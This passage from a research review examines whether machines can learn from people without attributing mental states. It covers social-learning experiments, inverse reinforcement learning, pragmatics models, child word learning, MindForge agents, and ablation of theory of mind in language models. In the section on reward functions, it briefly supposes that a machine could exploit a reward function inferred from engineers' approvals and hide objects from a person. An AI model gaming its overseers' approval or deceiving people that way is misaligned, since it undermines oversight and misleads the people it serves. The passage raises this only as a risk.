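The agents in the simulation infer that a player who stops has probably found the circle. In practice, they go to whoever has stopped, a rule that an agent could follow at level 0. Hawkins and colleagues did not simulate an agent that learns this rule by association. They doubt that people started with such a rule, because the game was new to them and the sign of success varies from game to game. In a further experiment, with 454 people, the controls were different, so successful players spun in place instead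 of stopping. Larger groups still did better than smaller ones, but their advantage was smaller when the scores were noisier. This was partly because people settled for worse places, which made spinning weaker evidence of a good place.

But participants could have learned the sign while playing, since they also stopped or spun when they were scoring. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, found in six experiments with 1,941 people that participants changed whom they learned from according to the rewards they received. In their simulations, learning which features of other people go with reward could produce familiar strategies such as copying successful people. Vélez and Gweon, in *Learning from other minds*, object that human learners are more capable than they appear in models of this kind, because they can draw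 flexible conclusions from a single observation. They argue that models of social learning "need minds", by which they mean a model of how other people's hidden mental states cause their actions.

Both could be right about different situations. A learner with time to find out that stopping goes with success can use stopping as a cue, but one that sees an unfamiliar sign only once needs another way to interpret it, such as knowing what the other person wants.

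### Goals as advice

People can also pass on goals in words, so the learner doesn't have to infer them. In *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023) modelled the evolution of learners that acquire either procedures or goals, and found that the better strategy depends on how quickly the environment changes.

Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, then tested a similar idea with 1,093 people in 12 small cultures of six generations each. Participants chose a bait and fished 12 times, and could edit the advice they had received before passing it on. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10%. The fish that each bait usually caught stayed the same in half the cultures and switched every generation in the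 rest, though nobody told the participants about the switch. The value of each kind of fish never changed. Advice from people who had chosen the right bait more often was more likely to reach the next generation.

The experimenters expected stable cultures to pass on which bait to use, and changing cultures to pass on which fish to catch. After the best bait changes, a participant who follows the previous generation's bait advice catches the valuable fish only 10% of the time, but advice to look for that fish is still good.

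In the last generation of the stable cultures, 95.5% of messages mentioned a bait and 23.6% mentioned a fish. In the changing cultures, 78.7% mentioned a fish, as predicted, but 79.8% mentioned a bait, which the experimenters had not expected. Most of the messages that mentioned a bait explained which bait caught which fish, and this information was often out of date. That may be why choices improved over the generations only in the stable cultures.

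The experiment supports the idea that knowing a goal is more useful than knowing a procedure when the world changes. It doesn't show that learners must infer goals from behaviour, because the participants were given the goals in writing. "Catch this fish" also describes a valuable outcome without describing anyone's mind, so a machine could follow the advice at level 0. Understanding less explicit advice might require more than level 0.

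### Is an inferred reward function a mental state?

When a robot infers a reward function from someone's behavior, it may be attributing a preference to her or only summarizing what she does. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) inferred reward functions to teach tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to balance different aims. They "think of the expert as trying to maximize a reward function", but the algorithm doesn't require the expert to have one in mind.

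*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a succinct form of an agent's preferences that another agent can use, even in slightly different circumstances. But a reward function fitted to a thermostat would correctly predict that the heating will come on when someone opens a window, and few people would conclude from this that the thermostat wants to be warm.

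Whether the learner attributes a preference doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator has it. A robot that stores "prefers olives to jam" in its record of the woman, and uses this to predict which cupboard she will open, attributes a preference to her at level 2. It does so even if nothing in her brain corresponds to the numbers it has stored.

A robot can also take the inferred reward function as its own objective and keep no record of where it came from. Even if it represented her goals while learning, it keeps only a description of a task. It could still go around the dishwasher to fetch the olives, but it could not use her choice of the left cupboard to find jam for the boy, because that requires a record that the preference for olives is hers.

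A designer could therefore let a machine infer the goal of a task but bar it from recording each person's preferences. The machine would keep much of the benefit of inference for learning skills, and it could handle differences in taste roughly as Witt and colleagues' participants did, by discounting other people's results.

However, calling the reward function a mere description would not make it safe. A machine that infers a reward function from engineers' decisions to approve or reject its designs could exploit that function, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared. But to hide a jar where the woman won't look, the machine also needs to know where she believes the jar is, which a reward function alone doesn't represent.

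## Does learning through conversation require a model of the speaker?

A woman who wants a robot to open a jar of olives can tell it to twist the lid to the left. People learn a great deal this way, from instructions, explanations and answers to their questions. But a speaker's words often leave out part of what she means. If she holds out the jar and says "this one's stuck again", she is probably asking for help, although her sentence only describes the jar.

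The philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how listeners fill this gap. He distinguished sentence meaning, which is the literal content, from speaker meaning, which includes whatever else the speaker intends the listener to recognize (Demberg 2020, *Pragmatics*). For Grice, understanding someone means recognizing such an intention. On this view, the robot understands the woman only if it recognizes that she wants it to realize that she is asking for help. Her intention is about what the robot will come to believe, so recognizing it takes at least level 3 attribution. If all understanding works like this, exclusion would rule out all learning from conversation, not only Tomasello's instructed learning. Strickland and Jacob's view has the same consequence.

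### The blue square

Grice also thought that listeners can work out unstated meanings by assuming that speakers follow maxims such as telling the truth, giving enough information and not wasting words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the mathematical version of this idea that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012.

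In their example, a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model has three layers:

1. A literal listener considers only which objects a word is true of. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each.
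2. A speaker predicts what the literal listener would conclude from each word, and favours words that would lead to the right object.
3. A pragmatic listener hears the word and works out which object would have made the speaker likely to choose it.

The speaker chooses according to this rule:

P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × (log L − C))

L is the probability that the literal listener assigns to the right object after hearing the word, and C is the penalty for saying it. α measures how strongly the speaker prefers better words. If α is 1 and all words have the same penalty, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to L.

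For the blue circle, "circle" would lead the literal listener to the right object with certainty, and "blue" would do so half the time. The speaker therefore says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says each with probability 1/2. If the listener had no reason to expect one object over another, Bayes' rule gives:

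P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

The listener leans towards the square because someone who meant the circle would probably have said so. The effect is larger with a more careful speaker. If α is 4, the speaker says "blue" for the circle only one time in 17, and the probability of the square rises to 0.89. The listener's prior expectations also matter. With the original speaker, if the listener already thought the circle three times as likely as the square, "blue" would lower the circle's probability only from 0.75 to 0.67.

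This is inverse planning applied to words, since the listener asks which goal would explain the speaker's choice of words. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank review extensions in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's aims and use of words. These can account for vagueness, exaggeration, irony and metaphor. For example, if the woman says the jar weighs a ton, the robot can infer that she means to convey her annoyance, not the jar's weight.

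### Can a listener reach 0.6 without modelling anyone?

In an online version of the game, the model's predictions matched people's judgements almost perfectly. But a listener could get the same number by counting, without any idea of what a speaker wants or expects. If speakers refer to each object 60 times, they will say "blue" about 30 times for the blue square and 20 times for the blue circle. A robot that records which object each word turned out to mean will therefore also estimate the probability that "blue" means the blue square as 30/50 = 0.6.

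The counting robot would have to start counting again if the objects were a yellow cup and two yellow bowls. It could avoid this by learning a more general rule, such as that a speaker is less likely to mean an object if a clearer word for it was available. That rule is still at level 0 because it concerns only words and objects, and it would cover much everyday talk about things in plain view.

The rule fails when the two people have different information. Suppose a cereal box hides the blue circle from the speaker. When she says "blue", she can only mean the square, and a listener who tracks what she can see should be certain of this. The counting robot would still give the square a probability of 0.6. To fix this, the robot may only need to register what is in her line of sight. But if someone has swapped the contents of two jars without her knowing, and she asks for "the olives in the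 tall jar", the robot needs to know what she believes is in that jar.

Modelling the speaker can also mislead the listener. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues point out in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence* that a listener who reads too much into an ambiguous message may get it wrong if the speaker did not choose her words cooperatively. A two-year-old who says "blue" may have used the first word that came to mind, in which case 0.5 is the better estimate. People seem to allow for this, since they are more likely to take an ambiguous message literally if they think it comes from a child. This adjustment requires another judgement about the speaker, although a robot could make a rough one from her age.

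### Conversation with less mindreading

People usually reply to each other within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to work out what the speaker intends them to recognize. Several accounts therefore explain conversation with simpler processes.

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that people in conversation understand each other largely by coming to speak and picture things alike. Hearing a word or phrase makes it easier to use, so if one person calls something "the little jar", the other will probably call it that too. Pickering and Garrod think this alignment spreads from words and grammar to how the two people picture the situation. In earlier experiments by Garrod and Anthony Anderson, pairs of players who had to tell each other where they were in a maze soon came to describe their positions in the same way, usually without discussing how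 to do so.

Alignment works well when two people do a routine job together and can see the same things. A robot could achieve much of this alignment by reusing its partner's words for the same objects. Alignment works less well when the two people know different things, because they can agree on a phrase but take it to mean different things. They can also come to share a mistake. Pickering and Garrod accept that people sometimes have to model what the other person knows, but think they do so mainly when simpler ways of repairing a misunderstanding have failed.

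Conventions make many exchanges easier still. Someone who hears "salt, please" at the table needs only a learned link between the words and passing the salt. Conventions also don't have to start with insight into other minds. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of language models developed shared conventions just by interacting repeatedly, without negotiating them. These agents, like those in *TerraLingua*, may have attributed mental states anyway. Conventions don't help with a remark that nobody has made before, or with a familiar phrase used ironically.

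The philosopher Bart Geurts has proposed that speakers use words mainly to take on commitments. A woman who says "I'll bring the olives" is committed to bringing them, whatever she privately intends, and others can plan on it and complain if she doesn't. A robot could keep a public record of who has promised, asserted or agreed to what, which would help it deal with orders, bargains and contradictory claims without recording what anyone thinks. But if she arrives without olives, the robot can't tell from the record whether she lied, forgot or went to the wrong shop. It also can't tell from the record what she committed to if she only said "I could bring something".

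People may also rely on rules that take little effort and use mindreading only when they need it. Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested this in 2000 with a listener who could see some objects that a screen hid from the speaker. When the speaker asked for the small candle, listeners often looked first at the smallest one, which only they could see, and sometimes reached for it. Keysar took this to mean that listeners start from their own point of view and correct it afterwards. Other researchers have found that listeners take the speaker's view at least partly into account from early on, so it is unclear how much people limit their use of mindreading.

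On this account, a machine without mindreading would manage most ordinary talk but fail in the cases where people fall back on mindreading. It might not detect these failures, because the simpler rule still gives an answer. A machine that is unsure can ask "which candle?", much as a DAgger learner asks the demonstrator what to do. But it would have to detect when its interpretation is doubtful, and in the case of the hidden candle it would find no reason for doubt.

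### How infants work out what a word refers to

Children have to learn words before they can follow instructions, and here too a speaker's intentions might matter. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin had experimenters name a new toy while an infant was looking at a different one. Infants of about 18 months tended to look up, check where the speaker was looking and connect the word with the toy she was looking at. An infant that linked the word to whatever it was looking at itself would have learned the wrong meaning. In a later study by Baldwin and colleagues, infants of about this age who were playing with a toy did not learn its name when someone out of sight said it.

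These studies show that infants use information about the speaker, and are often cited as evidence that infants understand what the speaker means to refer to. But an infant might only have learned that a word usually goes with the thing the speaker is looking at. An infant following that rule uses the speaker's eyes as a pointer, which is level 0. The rule would also explain why infants learned nothing when they heard a voice but couldn't see the speaker's eyes.

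Learners might even manage without gaze if they heard each word often enough. A child who hears "ball" in many different scenes could notice that a ball is usually there, even if some of the scenes are misleading. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much could be learned this way, using recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered 61 hours, or about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, and provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

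Vong and colleagues trained one network to turn frames into lists of numbers and another to do the same with utterances. Training made the two lists more similar when a frame and an utterance had occurred together, and less similar when they had not. To test a word, the researchers showed the system four frames and recorded which one it rated most similar to the word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

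| What Vong and colleagues tested, on 22 everyday concepts | Correct |
|---|---|
| The trained system | 61.6% |
| The same system, with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% |
| The same system, with an untrained visual network | 38.0% |
| CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% |

The system therefore learned the words because they occurred together with the matching scenes. It had no component for goals, gaze or beliefs, so a learner can acquire at least some words from a child's experience without one.

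The system did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. It was right 34.7% of the time on 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background, and it scored above 50% on only 16 of them. It also confused some words that occur together. The child's parents talked about hands mainly when the child was playing in sand, so the system linked "hand" with sand. A learner that noticed what the parent was looking at or pointing to might have avoided this. All the tested words named things and places. Vong and colleagues expect verbs and abstract words to be harder to learn from still frames, and they don't address how words relate to beliefs and intentions.

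A child wore the camera, which also complicates the comparison with Baldwin's infants. If the child turned to see what its mother was talking about, the camera turned too, and the toy she named appeared in the frame. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's attention and social engagement contributed to their results. The system may therefore have benefited from the child's social skills while having none of its own.

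They also trained a simple classifier on frames that people had labelled by hand, and estimated that one labelled example was worth at least seven from ordinary speech. A learner that could always tell which object a speaker meant would have something closer to labelled examples. A machine that can't tell may therefore be able to make up for it with more data.

### Later work with children's recordings

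Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the exercise with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original child. On 41 concepts, the best systems for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. After watching the videos, they suspect that the lowest score came from a home where both parents often discussed things unrelated to what the child could see. For the original child, about three and a half times as much data raised the score on the 22 concepts only from 56.9%, with the same automatic transcription, to 63.2%, so more experience of the same kind did little to make up for a lack of clearer experience.

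Speech seems to match what a child sees only rarely in other families as well. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, used CLIP to measure this match for 19 children. The match was close for only about 12.6% of utterances, ranging from around 8% in some families to 16% in others. Many of the rest were about absent things, such as cows in Ohio. CLIP gave low scores to some pairs of utterances and images that people could match, so the true share may be higher. Even so, a child who learns only from words and objects that occur together has to learn from a small part of what people say, or find a way to pick out the useful moments, such as following the speaker's gaze.

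Critics also objected that the 2024 system went through the same recordings hundreds of times in shuffled order, which no child does. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a system on the recordings in a single chronological pass. It scored 43%, compared with 57% for repeated, shuffled training and 27.5% for a simple single pass. The system still went back over stored experience, and its memory could hold more than half of the video. With the memory cut to about an eighth of the video, the score fell to 38%.

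*Objects Before Words* (2026) reports a gain of 2.6 percentage points over the 2024 system from tracking objects through a few moments of video before matching them with words. Such improvements concern vision and memory, and none of these systems has a component for following a speaker's gaze. The results therefore show that a machine can learn some nouns by association, but not how many more it would learn, or how much sooner, if it also attended to the speaker.

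### What teachers represent about learners

A learner may need less insight into a speaker who understands the learner better. Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach someone the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. The model that best described their choices picks the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right answer. The researchers also gave the examples to another 140 people and confirmed that the teachers could predict how well learners would do. Activity in brain regions specialized for social information, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, tracked how strongly a learner should believe the right answer after seeing the examples.

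This is good evidence that human teachers represent what learners believe. It doesn't show that they have to, because the evidence is only correlational, and nobody disabled those brain regions to see whether the teaching got worse. Some people also teach without much mindreading. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* reports that some participants reasoned about what a learner did not know while others used rules that take less effort, and that the setting affected which strategy they used. People reasoned about the learner more often after practising a task in which they marked what the learner might not know.

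In that task, a learner moves down through a network of points, collecting the reward at each. The learner knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees all of them, watches the learner take one route, and may then reveal one connection. In a made-up example, the learner goes from a point worth 8 to one worth 9 and finishes at one worth 1, although another connection leads from the 9 to a point worth 6. If the teacher just reveals the connection between the two highest-value points, it will be the one from 8 to 9, which the learner has already used. If the teacher instead considers why the learner finished at 1, they will infer that the learner doesn't know about the connection to the 6. Revealing that connection lets the learner earn 5 more points.

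Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave the same task to a range of language models. Most of the models taught well, and the formula that best fitted their choices infers which connections the learner is missing. Rules based on reward and formulas that ignore the learner fitted less well. The models gave sensible answers when asked to mark the connections the learner probably didn't know, but doing so did not reliably improve their teaching, though it had helped people. The fit is evidence only about behaviour, so the models may represent the learner's knowledge internally or reach the same choices in another way.

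Teachers who think about learners may also teach differently. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people made bead necklaces to teach others a set of patterns. Reasoning about the learners' mental states led them to make simpler necklaces than chance would produce. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a teaching model uses a few examples to predict where a weaker model needs help and to tailor explanations to it. This improved the weaker model's performance on later problems too.

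### MindForge

In *MindForge* (a 2024 preprint, revised in 2025), Lică, Colle and colleagues built agents that learn from one another by talking and that keep explicit records of one another's beliefs. They also ran the agents without one of the steps that use these records, which comes close to a direct test of whether the records help.

The agents play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. They extend an earlier agent called Voyager, in which a language model writes short programs to control a character. Voyager relied on GPT-4, and with smaller models it failed at tasks as simple as picking up a block of dirt. Some of these failures came from faulty programs and others from false beliefs, such as the belief that digging up dirt requires a tool.

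A MindForge agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, its task, its conversations and its partner. If it fails at a task, it asks its partner for help in the game's chat. When a message arrives, the agent goes through three steps:

1. The language model updates a record of what the partner perceives, believes, wants and does.
2. Another request asks the language model to take the partner's perspective and describe what the partner knows and needs.
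3. The agent uses this description to write its reply.

Each round of conversation has six messages. In the main comparison, a weak agent running on the model Mixtral-8x7B tried to collect dirt with help from an agent running on GPT-4. Lică and colleagues then repeated the test without the perspective-taking step, with 24 trials in each condition.

| Rounds of talk | Succeeded with perspective-taking | Succeeded without it |
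|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 54% |

Conversation clearly helped. Before any talk, 7 of 24 agents succeeded. After three rounds, 16 succeeded with perspective-taking and 13 without it. These are gains of 38 and 25 percentage points, so about two thirds of the gain remained when perspective-taking was removed. The difference of three agents, or about 13 percentage points, is smaller than the standard error of a difference between two groups of this size, which is about 14 points. The gap did widen from round to round, as one would expect if perspective-taking helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

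Lică and colleagues think perspective-taking helped because the stronger agent could give more relevant advice as it got to know the weaker agent's situation. If so, the gain came from the teacher's model of the learner. The experiment did not compare removing perspective-taking from the teacher alone with removing it from the learner alone, so it does not show how much the learner gains by modelling its teacher.

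The records were also unreliable. In one example, the strong agent wrote that its partner "knows" it needs a wooden axe to cut a log, although players can cut logs with their bare hands in Minecraft. The strong agent recorded its partner's belief correctly but didn't notice that it was false, which is what a teacher most needs to know. In another example, a weak agent with the same mistaken idea corrected it after a conversation, which only required replacing one stored sentence about logs with another.

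A human expert gave more effective advice than GPT-4. When the expert advised the Mixtral agent through the chat, the agent's success rate at collecting dirt rose from 29% to 87%. The expert could see the agent's stored beliefs, whereas GPT-4 had to infer them from what the agent said. Knowing exactly what the agent believed may have helped, but people may also just explain things better.

### Structured records, novices and copied transcripts

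Lică and colleagues also compared their structured record, which separates what a partner perceives, believes, wants and does, with a looser prompt that asks the language model to take the partner's perspective in two steps. With Llama 3.1-70B as the weak agent, 45% of agents made a pickaxe after three rounds with the structured record and 41% with the looser prompt. For mining iron, the figures were 62% and 58%. Each gap is one agent out of 24. Both formats have the model attribute mental states, so the comparison tests only how it should do so, and the results give little reason to prefer either format.

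Modeling a partner helped little when the partner had no useful knowledge. When two agents running on the same small model talked to each other without an expert, none of the three small models did better at collecting dirt or wood, and most did worse. The agents seem to have reinforced each other's mistakes, as the alignment account would predict. Mixtral agents that had first received some guidance from GPT-4 could help each other, and the share that succeeded rose from 62% to 79% over seven rounds. Without an expert, two Llama 3.1-70B agents also improved at making a pickaxe, from 20% to 33%, perhaps because they started with more knowledge.

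Some agents kept what they had learned after the conversation ended. Mixtral agents that had talked to an expert later collected dirt on their own in 42% of trials, up from 29%. They also got slightly better at collecting wood, which nobody had taught them. Mistral-7B, another small model, was no better at collecting dirt than before.

The researchers also tried to teach Mistral-7B without conversation. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Minecraft manuals and records of GPT-4's reasoning and programs. This is close to behavioural cloning. The model's success rate stayed at 7% for collecting dirt and rose from 4% to 12.5% for collecting wood, a gain of two agents out of 24. It also became wordier, less decisive and worse at following instructions.

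The same small model reached 37.5% on dirt and 33% on wood as a MindForge agent with no partner, so much of the improvement came from how the framework organizes beliefs and memories rather than from understanding a partner. The failure of cloning also concerns one small model and one set of training records. Cloning has taught robots harder tasks than picking up dirt, and a better choice of records might have worked here too.

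### What the ablation leaves in place

Removing the perspective-taking step takes away an explicit prompt, but the language model still processes the conversation and may represent the partner's beliefs in order to continue it sensibly. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that poker-playing agents built on language models developed detailed models of their opponents without being prompted to, but only if they had a lasting memory. MindForge agents have such a memory, so the 54% that succeeded without the perspective-taking step may still have attributed mental states. The ablation therefore measures the value of attributing mental states explicitly, beyond any attribution the model already does implicitly.

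The explicit step can even be harmful. Szlatincsán and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents, each made up of a robot and a simulated human, do household jobs together without talking. Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort with all four language models tested. But when the agents also had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons. They mentioned their partners much more often but did not coordinate better. This result does not contradict MindForge, because predicting an action differs from attributing a belief, and the longer prompts may themselves have distracted the agents. It does suggest that an agent can gain more from seeing what its partner does than from being told to think about the partner.

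MindForge suggests that an agent built without an explicit mindreading component would lose about a third of the benefit of talking in a simple teaching task, and possibly none of it. It doesn't estimate the effect of a stricter ban on mindreading. To do that, researchers would have to disable whatever the language model itself uses to keep track of its partner's beliefs, and then see whether the agent could still learn that it doesn't need an axe.

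## Can mental-state reasoning be removed from a language model?

MindForge's agents run on language models, which learned about axes and other people's mistakes by predicting text. During training, a model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. This is behavioural cloning with writers as the demonstrators, and it has given machines access to far more human culture than any robot has learned from demonstrations in a kitchen. Language models are therefore the best place to test one way of excluding mental-state attribution, which is to remove the ability after a machine has learned from people.

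### What predicting text might require

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on text comes to infer the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote it. A film review by a bored critic continues differently from one by a relative of the director, so a model that infers which of them wrote it will predict the next words better. Because this ability reduces prediction errors, it would emerge in training without anyone building it in.

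In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compared language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have discovered without discovering anything themselves. In 2025, Henry Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know. A library can preserve a recipe for centuries without representing what the cook wanted, and on this view a language model might transmit patterns in much the same way.

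*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute between researchers who regard language models as "stochastic parrots" and those who think fluent language requires a model of whatever produced the text. The paper points out that a learner could pick up grammar from local patterns fairly easily. Implied meaning is harder to learn that way because it depends on what the speakers have in mind, which the text shows only indirectly.

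These views are less opposed than they look, since a technology's role in society doesn't determine what happens inside it. A language model could work like a library for its users and still track people's beliefs to predict the next word.

### How language models do on theory-of-mind tests

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do, on forty stories that a research assistant wrote to rule out memorization. But in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that such results could be fragile. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the earlier model GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person could not see the popcorn.

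Newer models do better when the tests are altered. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1. They were almost perfect on the classic tests and on stories involving lies, jokes and white lies. They also solved most of a new set of stories altered in the ways Ullman had suggested.

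Nearly all the models still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Anyone who pictures the room will probably realize that Adu can see the flower when he comes back. Claude labelled the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models cannot picture the scene, though it also looks as if Claude relied on a familiar story instead of the details of the new one. They think written reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, and doubt that it gives them a new way of thinking about minds.

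Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, avoid familiar stories by having a program generate random ones about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and R1 got every answer right on the classic story, but only 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. In a harder test with 100 events per story, models had to answer questions such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. A matched question asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, which has the same answer but mentions no beliefs. Every model did worse on the belief question, including GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test. (Later models may do better.)

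Models from the Qwen 3.5 family never got a belief question right when they got the matched factual question wrong. One would expect this if tracking beliefs depends on tracking who went where, and it is an early sign that removing the first ability while keeping the second could be difficult.

### Switching off the units that respond to beliefs

If theory of mind uses some of the same mechanisms as other skills, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the others. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this with 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets about pragmatics, meaning what speakers convey beyond their literal words. The models' average scores on the two correlated at 0.68. Larger models tend to do better at everything, which could explain some of the correlation. But when size and type of training were controlled for, a model's theory-of-mind score still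 predicted its pragmatics score better than its score on grammar and simple inference did.

They then looked for shared machinery inside 20 of the models, with a method borrowed from brain imaging:

1. Give the model stories that require thinking about a mental state and similar stories that don't. In one belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. In a comparison story, a printed bus schedule goes out of date when the transit agency changes a departure time.
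2. Just before the model answers, record the activity of every unit, which is a single number in the output of one of the model's layers.
3. Find the units whose activity differs most reliably between the two kinds of story, and keep at most the top 1%.
4. Set these units to zero and test the model again.
5. As a control, do the same with an equal number of units that showed the least difference.

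Tsvilodub and colleagues also used stories about economic games, moral responsibility and communication to find units. The table combines the results for all models and stories. The numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, and the ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals.

| Ability | Harm from removing the selected units | Harm beyond that of the control removal |
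|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| General language | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | not given |

Removing the selected units hurt performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics, as one would expect if the two rely on the same mechanisms. But removing the control units did roughly three quarters as much damage, so most of the harm came from removing units at all rather than these particular ones. The extra damage came mainly from units identified using stories about beliefs and economic games. Removing the units identified using stories about communication, which should have mattered most for pragmatics, did no more damage than removing control units.

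The experiment also does not show that the removal spared general language. The estimated harm to general language could be zero, but so could the difference between that harm and the harm to pragmatics (0.17, with a range from −0.07 to 0.41). Removing the units also hurt entity tracking, which means following what is where as a text describes changes, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. It affected other tests, such as drawing analogies, less consistently. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared machinery "suggestive", which seems right. It is even weaker evidence that this method could remove mental-state reasoning cleanly.

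### A tiny change with wide effects

A more precise intervention might work better. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that matter most for false-belief tasks. They estimated each parameter's importance from how sharply the model's error on these tasks changes after a small change to that parameter. They then did the same with ordinary web text and excluded any parameters that mattered for language in general, which left at most 50 in every million. They replaced each of these with the average of the others in its part of the network.

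This change was enough to lower the average theory-of-mind score of Llama 3 8B from 62% to 49%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so Wu and colleagues appeared at first to have found the parameters a designer would want to remove.

But the models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how the models track word order. Each position in a text draws information from other positions through attention, and rotary position encoding adjusts how strongly two positions interact based on the distance between them. The sensitive parameters affect the signals that this encoding relies on most. After they were changed, attention went to the wrong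 places, and one part of the network that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

The parameters therefore seem to be important for reading a text accurately, and false-belief stories are hard to answer correctly without accurate reading. The individual scores fit this explanation. One version of Llama 3 improved on stories about a mislabelled container, from 87.5% to 96%, but got much worse at recognizing when the person knew what was inside. In Jamba, which lacks rotary position encoding, Wu and colleagues found no small set of parameters whose alteration significantly harmed theory of mind.

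The researchers reported whichever amount of change to the model did the most harm to theory of mind, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would on fresh stories. Still, they tried to protect the model's general language ability and did not fully succeed.

### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

Damage to several skills at once doesn't prove that they use the same machinery, since a blow to the head can also affect several skills. Better evidence comes from finding out which parts of a model are active in each task and what they contribute. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this mainly in the model Qwen2.5-14B, using three kinds of question:

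- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and then the owner drives it to Juniper Lane. Where will she go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves. Where does the picture show it?
- A short Python program makes a copy of a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case, something preserves an earlier state of the world after the world has changed. Each question also has a version in which nothing goes out of date. In these versions, Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives after the change, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so any change shows up under both names.

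Sahin and colleagues examined the model's 1,920 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They ran the model on one version of a question, saved the output of a single head, and inserted it while the model was answering another version. The measure of a head's importance was how far this pushed the model towards the other answer:

effect of a head = (score of other answer − score of correct answer, after the swap) − (the same difference before the swap)

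The 1,920 effects form a pattern for each kind of question. When the versions compared differed only in whether something was out of date, the pattern for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. So the heads that respond to a false belief are largely the same ones that respond to an old photograph or a copied list.

These heads are mostly in the middle and later layers. A largely separate group, in still later layers, retrieves the answer. When both the answer and whether something was out of date changed, the sum of the two groups' separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined pattern.

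The heads could still be doing different things in different tasks despite the matching patterns, so Sahin and colleagues tested whether a signal from one task works in another. For 22 of the heads, they calculated the average difference in output between questions where something was out of date and questions where nothing was. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code, then added each difference to the same heads while the model answered other questions. The table shows how far each signal shifted the answers, beyond the effect of a random change of the same size. Each figure is a percentage of the shift produced by a signal from the same kind of question.

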